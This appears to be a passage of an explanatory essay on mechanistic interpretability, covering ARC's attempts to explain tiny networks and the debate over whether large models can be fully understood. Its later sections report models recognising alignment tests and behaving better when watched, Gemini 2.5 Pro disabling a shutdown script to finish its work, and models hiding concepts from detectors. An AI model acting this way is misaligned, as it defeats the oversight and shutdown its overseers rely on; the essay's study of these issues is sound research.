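| That a and b agree to 1 part in 2,048 in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after these checks, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the selection that training applied, since training probably had to adjust a and b until they almost agreed. But nobody measured how many bits of selection training used.

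### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC calls its analysis of the ten-parameter network "brute force" because it checked the regions one by one. In each region, a neuron is either active or at zero at each step, so two neurons and two steps allow at most 16 patterns, of which six occur. The 32-parameter network has four neurons and reads three numbers, one per step, so it has up to 4,096 possible patterns. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, which raises the limit to 2^160, or about 10^48. Most of these patterns may never occur, but even one bit for each of a million regions would far exceed the roughly 14,000 bits needed to store the weights. Training can't have used more bits of selection than the weights contain.

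The 32-parameter network is 98.5% accurate. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together, which reduced the number of checks. Their estimate of the network's accuracy was about as good as one from sampling with the same amount of computation. They think they more or less fully understand this network, though they are less sure than for the smaller one. They also used what they learned to build a 99.99% accurate version by hand.

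For the 432-parameter network, they looked for neurons with a meaning and decoded five of the 16. Neuron 2 contains roughly the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Neuron 4 contains the amount by which the latest number beat that record. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum: neuron 7 uses the maximum of the whole list so far, neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. If the weights exactly followed the pattern ARC found, the list 3, 5, 4, 1 would give these activations:

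| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In the last row, neuron 7 has the value 4 because the maximum, 5, exceeds the latest number by 4. Neuron 6 also has the value 4, so leaving out the number 4 doesn't change the maximum. Neuron 1 has the value 3, so leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum to 4. The largest number must therefore be 5 and the second-largest 4. ARC built a network by hand that does this for all ten positions with 99% accuracy.

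However, the hand-built network needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't be an exact copy. Most of its other 11 neurons have strong connections to many neurons, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five decoded neurons are also approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons get more complex. ARC therefore couldn't use what it had learned to estimate the network's accuracy well.

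### Attempts to finish the explanation

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Several replies made progress in explaining how the network works. One reader found that a simple formula closely fits the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula uses only the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with multipliers that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared.

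Keane, another reader, set every number in the list to zero except the two largest, and the accuracy rose to 100%. The network's mistakes therefore seem to come from the other eight numbers interfering with a method that otherwise works. Removing almost any neuron badly hurt the accuracy, so the 11 undecoded neurons also contribute to the result. With only two nonzero numbers, Keane could work out which neurons are active at each step, which reduces the rest of the calculation to a fixed set of multiplications and additions. But each ordered pair of positions has a different set, so the ten positions require 90 sets.

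None of this yet estimates the accuracy on ordinary lists. Such an estimate would have to deduce the interference from the weights rather than observe it. Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. When ARC announced a related contest later in 2026, it still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging, "even for tiny models".

The contest concerns networks with random weights, which ARC hopes to understand first and then follow through training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates how the activations are distributed in each layer without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes as accurate as sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. But it relies on the activations staying close to a bell curve, and training can make them depart from it in complicated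 ways.

Depth makes the problem harder even in untrained networks. The networks in the contest's first phase had 32 layers, and clever forms of sampling still led, according to jamesrahenry, who came 133rd of 311. One team calculated that even a perfected version of the standard formulas would have come about fifth. An ARC researcher also wrote about using the structure that training creates to improve such estimates, and said the group doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

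### Whether the standard measures understanding

A person can understand how a network works without being able to estimate its accuracy. The two neurons in the ten-parameter network compare the numbers in opposite directions. This explains the network's method, and many people would be satisfied with that explanation, but it leaves out a tiny mismatch between weights that the error rate depends on. Keane's results likewise explain something important about the larger network's mistakes, but not how often those mistakes occur.

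An estimate can also be exact without providing much understanding. A powerful computer could check every region of a deep network and report its accuracy to many decimal places, but a person would learn only that number. Under surprise accounting, this kind of explanation fails because it uses far more bits than the weights contain. ARC would accept a list of memorised answers only if no other explanation used fewer bits in total.

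Surprise accounting also has a weakness, because the count depends on which alternatives a person considers. Noticing that the circuit's last gate is an OR adds one bit because the only alternative was an AND. If the gate could have been any of the 16 possible two-input gates, the same observation would add four bits. For a real network, somebody has to decide what the weights might otherwise have been, and that choice could affect whether they judge the network to be fully understood.

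Neither of ARC's measures requires an explanation that people can read. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm would use it. Such an explanation might be very useful for safety and still fail the requirement that its parts have meanings someone can state. ARC's failure with 432 parameters shows that nobody has found an explanation complete enough to predict the network's accuracy efficiently. It doesn't rule out a human-scale explanation, because neither measure tests for one.

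### A larger network that was easier to explain

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explained a small transformer with more than 200,000 parameters, about 500 times as many as the network ARC failed to explain. The transformer had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In this case the clock had 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7.

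The network turns each of the two numbers into a position on a circle and combines these positions to get the position of their sum. It then scores each possible answer based on the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer scores highest because its angle is zero, which gives the largest possible cosine, 1.

One circle isn't enough to separate the answers clearly. If each one-hour step moves 14/113 of the way around, eight steps move 112/113, almost back to the start. An answer that is wrong by 8 therefore scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network uses five circles, with steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of the way around. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 only about 1.4.

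Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights and activations. The five-circle formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and removing any of the five circles made the predictions worse. A person can follow this explanation and use it to predict the effect of a change, so it does well on the tests of human-scale explanation. Much of the support, though, came from measuring the network as it ran. The researchers observed that its neurons behave as if they multiply waves, but did not show from the weights how neurons that only replace negative sums with zero can produce this behavior, which ARC's standard would require.

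The two explanations had to meet different standards, but comparing them still suggests that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. Modular addition follows the same rule throughout, so one formula covers all 12,769 pairs of numbers. Finding the second-largest number is a less regular task, and the network that does it has only 16 neurons. Its small size may be part of why it is hard to understand, if each neuron has to serve several purposes. The weight-sparse transformers had far more weights, yet some of their circuits were easy to understand.

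ARC's executive director argues in *Returning to ARC* that neural networks are not different in kind from the systems that mathematicians and physicists have learned to explain, "just quantitatively more complex". This view depends on two uncertain claims, that a good explanation always exists and that finding it isn't much harder than training the network was. The director considers the first very likely but puts the chance of the second below even. The 432-parameter network is consistent with both estimates, because nothing about it suggests that an explanation doesn't exist, but explaining it was evidently much harder than training it.

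### Finding the smallest circuit, and choosing between explanations

Theoretical results also suggest that explaining networks will be hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied the problem of finding the smallest set of neurons that is enough to produce a network's output. They proved that many versions of this problem are computationally hard, which means that no method can solve every case quickly unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. In the worst case, the number of sets a computer may have to check doubles with each added neuron.

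*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small on the name-choosing task. The number of combinations doubles with each added head, so testing all of the model's 144 heads this way would require about 2 × 10^43.

The hardness result applies to methods that must find the smallest circuit in every possible network of the kind studied, including networks that nobody would ever train. The problem might be easier for trained networks, and a somewhat larger circuit might be good enough. Adolfi and colleagues also found weaker problems that computers can solve quickly, such as finding a circuit with at least one neuron whose removal would break the circuit. But researchers can't assume that a circuit is the smallest one just because their search stopped there.

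Even an unlimited search might turn up more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list the possible explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the same intervention tests. The result depends on the criteria they used for a good explanation, and stricter criteria might leave fewer candidates.

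The nine-parameter network from the start has this problem too. One explanation is that it counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. Another is that it takes 1 if at least one input is on and subtracts 1 if both are. The "at least one" value is the first neuron's activation minus the second's, which is 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the four input combinations.

Interventions support both explanations. With both inputs on, setting the second neuron to 0 changes the output to 2, as the first explanation predicts. To test the second explanation, a researcher has to change both activations, from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0. This removes "both are on" but keeps "at least one" at 1, because the difference between the activations is still 1. The network then outputs 1, as the second explanation predicts.

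This kind of disagreement does little harm because the two explanations are rewritten versions of each other. Used correctly, they give the same predictions about any change to the two neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network.

Different networks can also produce the same behaviour in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* examined 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether they had seen an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest sufficient set of hidden units had two units in ten networks, three in 19 and four in one. These sizes depend on the threshold for calling a set sufficient, and in ten of the 30 networks the size changed during training while the accuracy stayed the same. Someone who had fully explained one of these networks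 would therefore still have to examine the others.

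## The dispute over whether large networks can be understood

ARC's researchers could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions. Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to explain, since other researchers explained most of what a much bigger network does to add numbers on a 113-hour clock. But experts disagree about whether anyone will ever understand a large model completely, and about whether to keep trying. The most direct case against trying is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article in AI Frontiers by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott.

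### Fitting a terabyte into a paragraph

An explanation of a model should cover its behaviour and be short enough for a person to grasp, ideally in short-term memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any explanation of a large model can do both. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. An explanation that short must leave things out, and they expect it to omit the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the cases where a model is dangerous.

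Almost no terabyte file has an exact description that fits in a kilobyte. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are only 2^8,000 descriptions of that length, and each can specify only one file, while a terabyte file can take 2^8,000,000,000,000 forms.

However, training doesn't pick files at random, so it might produce one of the exceptions. The clock network was nearly one, since a short formula describes most of what it does. Hendrycks and Hiscott think such exceptions are unlikely among large models. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller and more efficient model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 answer to a question about explaining a network that recognises pedestrians. He said the task "would have been a solved problem ages ago" if simple rules for it existed.

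The cases an explanation misses can be numerous even if they are rare. If a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, an explanation that is right for 99.9% of them is wrong for 100,000. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people looking for an explanation tend to search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

Skeptics also doubt whether a model's reasoning consists of steps that a person could follow. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next because too many small influences went into the choice, and a large model may be similar. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it an assumption that models contain processes people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who defend mechanistic interpretability, also consider this a conjecture, but they are willing to work from it.

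### What an explanation has to contain

The argument about size depends on what an explanation of a model's behaviour has to do. An explanation that predicts every output must contain everything that affects an output, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that this won't fit in a paragraph. But an explanation can leave out a great deal if it only has to describe how the outputs are produced.

An explanation of a large network can leave out most of the facts the network has stored. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it reaches "Austin" partly by first identifying the state as Texas. If it handles other cities the same way, one description of these two steps covers all of them, and a person can look up individual facts as needed. The description would stay the same length even if the model were larger and stored a million more such facts.

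It is unclear how much of a large model's size this accounts for. Recognising a pedestrian isn't a matter of looking up facts, and it may depend on thousands of small regularities, such as how a leg looks when a parked car hides half of it. Explaining these would take a long time. But Hinton's remark shows only that programmers couldn't think of the rules, not that people couldn't follow them. The car neuron in InceptionV1 responds to windows above wheels, a rule that a person can easily follow even though it took training to put it in the network.

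A short explanation of a large model also doesn't imply that engineers could have built a smaller one. A textbook can explain in a few pages how a processor adds two numbers, but a computer still needs the processor to run programs.

The limit on short-term memory is the weakest part of the argument, because people can follow a long explanation one step at a time, as mathematicians do with proofs. They can also share the work, so no engineer has to know every part of an airliner if each team knows its own parts and how they connect to the others'. A neural network is harder to divide up, but the difficulty comes from its structure rather than its size, since nobody designed its connections to keep the parts separate.

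The unusual cases are a more serious problem. An incomplete explanation is less dangerous if people can see where it is incomplete. The error nodes in Anthropic's attribution graphs show researchers where this happens, as they did with the request in scrambled spelling. Barez and colleagues, however, write that turning a network's computation into a causal account that people can follow always loses information, and that the loss is hard to estimate because nobody understands the original computation well enough to make the comparison.

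### Computations without a shortcut

A more abstract objection is that the only way to find out what some computations do is to run them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. His best-known examples are very simple programs that update a row of cells, each either on or off.

In a program called Rule 90, a cell is on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on at the previous step. This is the same function the nine-parameter network computes. If a single cell is on at the start, exactly two cells are on after 1,024 steps, each 1,024 places from the starting cell. A person can work this out from a formula without calculating the steps in between.

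Rule 30 is almost as short. A cell turns on if exactly one of these statements was true at the previous step: its left neighbour was on, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was on. Starting from a single cell that is on, the central cell's states are on, on, off, on, on, on, off, off, and they continue without any obvious pattern. Nobody has found a way to predict the central cell's state at step one million without doing most of the work of computing the earlier steps.

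A large model might contain computations like Rule 30, which would make its behaviour hard to predict from an explanation, however well researchers labelled its parts. But irreducibility limits prediction more than it limits understanding. A person who knows Rule 30 knows exactly how each cell gets its state and can check any step. They can also expect about half of the central cells to be on, though they can't say in advance which ones.

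Rule 30 gets its complexity from running for many steps, while one pass through a language model has only dozens of layers, which leaves less room for a long computation with no shortcut. But a model that reasons in writing uses each token as input for the next, so a 64-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens passes through 640,000 layers in sequence. If irreducibility is a practical problem for language models, it is more likely to appear in long reasoning than in the choice of a single word.

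It is an open question whether trained networks contain irreducible computation, meaning computation with no shortcut for predicting its result. Training favors regularities that carry over to new examples, and a regularity is a kind of shortcut. A useful model is therefore unlikely to be irreducible throughout, but some parts of it could be.

### Ruling out hidden structure

People rarely want to know everything about a model. Someone who wants to know why it refuses dangerous requests needs to understand only the parts that produce the refusal, which might be few enough to follow. This seems to be the best reply to the argument about size, because it doesn't depend on the model being small.

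A reader made a strong objection to this reply in the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers. The reader grants that a person with plenty of time could take in only the details relevant to each question, but argues that to be certain of the answer, the person must also show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which requires taking in the whole model.

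In an invented example, ten parts of a model together add 5 to its score for refusing a request, and a researcher understands all ten. Another 990 parts each add or subtract 0.01. If these vary independently, their total is typically about 0.3 in either direction, and the model still refuses. But if they all subtract at once, they lower the score by 9.9 and the model complies. Examining a few of them would not reveal the danger, because each has too little effect to matter by itself. They would almost never all subtract at once by chance, but training could make them do so, or someone could by tampering with the training data.

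A defender of complete understanding might settle for strong evidence instead of certainty, as ARC does. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this approach but now thinks it is difficult in practice because of self-repair and attention heads that push against the right answer. The commenter also thinks that a project that gives up on certainty no longer deserves to be called ambitious.

The objection is right about certainty, but a person can have evidence about every part of a model without understanding every part. A program could check whether the 990 parts ever push in the same direction. But someone has to know what to check for, and the hidden structure may take a form that nobody has thought of. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, proposes that an AI assistant should understand the model completely and answer people's questions about it. People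 would then have to decide whether to believe the assistant, as they already do with AI-written explanations.

Another reader of Gao's essay, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find an explanation for each small region of a model's possible inputs but none for the model as a whole. This already happens in small networks. ARC needed six regions for its ten-parameter network, and Keane's partial account of the 432-parameter one requires 90 sets of calculations. A large model could need so many regions that listing them would not explain the model.

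### Four views of what researchers should do

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most hopeful of the prominent figures in the debate. AI Frontiers reports that in April 2025 he expected something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Amodei wants to understand models for reasons beyond safety. For example, AI systems can predict DNA and protein sequences, but biologists learn little from the predictions if they can't understand the patterns behind them. He also thinks opacity makes it harder to judge whether an AI system is sentient.

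Amodei's best evidence is his own company's work on attribution graphs, although these gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tested. His comparison with MRI is also vague. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that an MRI scan can show which areas of a brain are involved in a task but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. A scan of an AI system could therefore be very useful and still explain little, so it would be hard to say whether it had fulfilled Amodei's prediction.

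Gao defends seeking complete understanding as a long bet, though he says it "might not even be possible". He compares current research on models to finding a bug by adding print statements to a program, each of which reveals a little and may mislead. Mechanistic understanding would be like switching to a debugger, which shows what the program is doing, and suddenly noticing several false assumptions. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and people can't tell when a safety method will stop working if they don't know why it works.

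He admits that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures researchers can devise. One proposed strict measure is causal scrubbing, which replaces a part's activation with its activation on a different input, chosen so that the output should stay the same if the proposed explanation is right. Suppose someone claims that the first hidden neuron of the nine-parameter network detects only whether at least one input is on. Its activation for the inputs 1 and 0 should then also work when both inputs are on. But that activation is 1 instead of 2, so the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1 instead of 0, and the claim fails. The correct claim, that the neuron counts how many inputs are on, passes this test.

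Gao's best evidence is the progress on easier measures. His team's sparse models use about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks that he considers roughly as complex as choosing the name, which took 26 whole attention heads in GPT-2. The comparison somewhat favors the new work, because the team trained its models to be readable. Gao also says that neurons picked at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. He hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, from which researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. The main weakness of his position is that reaching this goal would still leave researchers far from interpreting the models people now use.

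Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up the same goal in favour of solving specific problems. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, recommends choosing a task that stands in for a future safety problem, trying the simplest method first and measuring whether it works. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

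The researchers knew very little about how the model recognised tests, and they got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Even so, subtracting it exposed behaviour that the tests had missed. But partial understanding makes such a result hard to interpret. The subtraction removed only some of the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% may not be the true rate either.

A later case shows the same difficulty more clearly. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse, but its tendency towards deception and self-preservation hardly changed. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, nobody knows whether the suppression removed 1% of the awareness or all of it. The lack of change in deception and self-preservation could therefore mean that the model behaves well when it isn't being watched,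 or that it still knew it was being tested. Anthropic also made the tests less obvious, which doesn't require knowing how much awareness was suppressed.

The pragmatic approach sometimes doesn't look inside the model at all. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to prioritise finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation is convincing and took little effort to find, but it depends on the written reasoning being an accurate guide to the model's behaviour.

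*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises this approach for making interpretability compete with methods that don't need to look inside the model. Studying a model's internals takes more resources, so interpretability research survives only if it beats those methods at a task, and the research that does may not be what taught people the most. Nanda's team would reply that a good task can measure understanding. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether other researchers find it.

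Hendrycks thinks AI researchers should study patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing circuits, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following molecules. He favours representation engineering, in which researchers look for the pattern that goes with a property such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it. According to AI Frontiers, his group has used this method to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and to remove dangerous knowledge from them.

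He argues that models often behave mostly the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that a network's organisation matters more than any single component. He also cites more than a decade of interpretability methods, including saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, that caused excitement and then disappointed. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from August 2025, Christopher Potts of Stanford replies that the research has already produced useful results. For example, the discovery of induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for another kind of language model. Such cases show that partial understanding is useful, but they don't bring complete understanding much closer.

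The main weakness of Hendrycks's position is that his argument about size applies to it too. A single direction for honesty simplifies a model far more than a circuit with thousands of connections does, so it should lose even more of the unusual cases. Temperature summarizes a gas well because the molecules are interchangeable and their differences average out, but a model trained to misbehave when given one particular phrase has a rare feature that an average would hide. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions found with one set of examples often work less well on related tasks. They add that such a direction can stop having an effect without any sign that it has.

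### Six research programmes

These four views are mostly about how much researchers should try to understand. Barez and colleagues divide the field into six "orientations", and the table shows their rating of each.

| Orientation | Aim | Scales to large models | Robust to deception | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve specific safety problems without complete understanding | High | Medium | Short |
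| Ambitious | Understand all the causes of a model's behaviour | Low | High | Long |
| Developmental | Explain how structures and abilities form during training | Low | Unknown | Long |
| Across time | Use knowledge of training to predict and prevent bad behaviour | Medium | Unknown | Medium |
| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | High | Low | Medium |
| Automated | Have AI systems find and describe the parts of a model | Medium | Low | Short |

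Introspective methods are the easiest to use, because anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. But a model that has memorised an answer may describe reasoning it never carried out, since its training rewarded plausible text. Training can make such reports more accurate, but Barez and colleagues still regard them as weak evidence that needs independent checks, and think they can't establish that a model has no hidden goal.

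The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the "high" rating for ambitious work assumes that the work succeeds. Barez and colleagues warn elsewhere in the survey that a capable model could learn to spread a computation over many components so that researchers can't find it. Each improvement in interpretability tools might then lead to models that are harder to understand.

The categories also overlap. Gao's team has an ambitious goal, but it pursues that goal by building sparse models instead of explaining existing ones. Using a simple probe during training as an early warning of bad behaviour would be both pragmatic and an example of interpretability across time.

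### Possible, in time and needed

People who argue about complete understanding of large networks often mix up whether it is possible, whether it can come soon enough to matter, and whether anyone needs it. The four views differ less on whether it is possible than their tone suggests.

| | Is it possible? | Can it come in time? | Is it needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Expects good diagnostic tools, which may fall short of it | Expects the tools within 5 to 10 years of 2025 | Considers understanding models overwhelmingly important |
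| Gao | Perhaps not | Makes no firm prediction | Thinks it would make safety methods far more dependable |
| Nanda's team | Can't rule it out | Considers it far out of reach | No, partial understanding has been enough for useful work |
| Hendrycks | Probably not | Advises planning on the assumption that it will fail | No, researchers can control models without it |

Nobody in the table claims to know that complete understanding is possible. Robert Wiblin introduces an interview with Nanda by saying that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead", while Nanda's team writes that it can't rule out the ambitious goals. These statements are compatible, because a goal can be possible but too unlikely to be worth pursuing. Nanda and Gao both accept that current methods are a long way from the goal, and disagree mainly about what researchers should do as a result.

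Researchers might also find it hard to tell when they have fully explained a network. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical problems that includes modular addition. In 2023 researchers proposed an explanation of how these networks work. In 2024 others argued that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third group showed that both were incomplete and proposed an account that covered both. These networks were far simpler than a chatbot. The improvement is encouraging, but each explanation might have looked complete when it appeared.

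Both sides can cite results from 2026. ARC's failure with a 432-parameter network suggests that complete explanations are far off. However, Cammarata's claim that most neurons already have one main meaning suggests that large models may be more orderly than they looked. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers have given up hope of a single technique that would reveal everything, and the field has since begun to feel exciting again.

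Whether understanding can come in time depends as much on the pace of AI progress as on interpretability research. A full explanation of a model in 2040 would not help anyone who had to decide in 2030 whether to trust one. Nanda's team thinks there is a real chance that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) will arrive within two to five years of the team's 2025 essay, so it prioritizes work that would be useful within that period. The team says it would want quick feedback even with twenty years left, because research without clear milestones can go on for a long time without progress.

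One commenter on Gao's essay thinks ambitious work could still succeed in time, because some current approaches look promising, the deadline may be more than a few years away, and AI systems may take over much of the work. The commenter calls an approach promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort with a lot of help from AI, which is a modest standard. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* also treats timing as the main question, and expresses confidence that researchers can build the necessary tools before superintelligent models are widely used. Goodfire sells interpretability, so its confidence is weaker evidence than its results. Barez and colleagues think the tools are falling further behind, because they can't scale as fast as models are improving. Training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of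 computing on specialised chips.

Whether people need to understand a network completely depends on what they want to do. Biologists who want to learn from a protein model need to understand the pattern it found, and a method that only controls the model won't give them that. For safety, methods that don't require this understanding may sometimes be enough. Barez and colleagues describe language models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers removed text about biological threats from the training data. The models resisted learning this material even after 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of it. The developers didn't have to explain how the models worked, but a model that can search the internet may still find the missing information there.

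The strongest case for needing a deep understanding is that training may hide a concept from researchers without removing it. Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that represents cats, and penalise the model during training whenever its activations point that way. Representing cats still helps the model predict text, so training may move the concept to another direction. The penalty then falls to zero and the researchers' detector stops working, but the model still represents cats. If the concept were deception, the researchers might conclude that they had removed it. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that researchers who understood the model could find the cause of the deception and correct that, instead of training against a warning signal. This seems plausible, but nobody has yet done it with a model large enough to show that it works.

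Barez and colleagues say that the link between understanding models and making them safer remains largely untested. In one recent comparison, AI agents that investigated models gained no clear benefit from current tools for reading activations. Barez and colleagues still expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, because it can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss. They consider ambitious research most suitable for someone who wants to guarantee that a model will never behave harmfully, and pragmatic research suitable for a team that needs a safeguard soon. They would let developers of ordinary AI services release a model that meets well-defined practical standards without explaining all of it, except for uses where mistakes would be especially serious.
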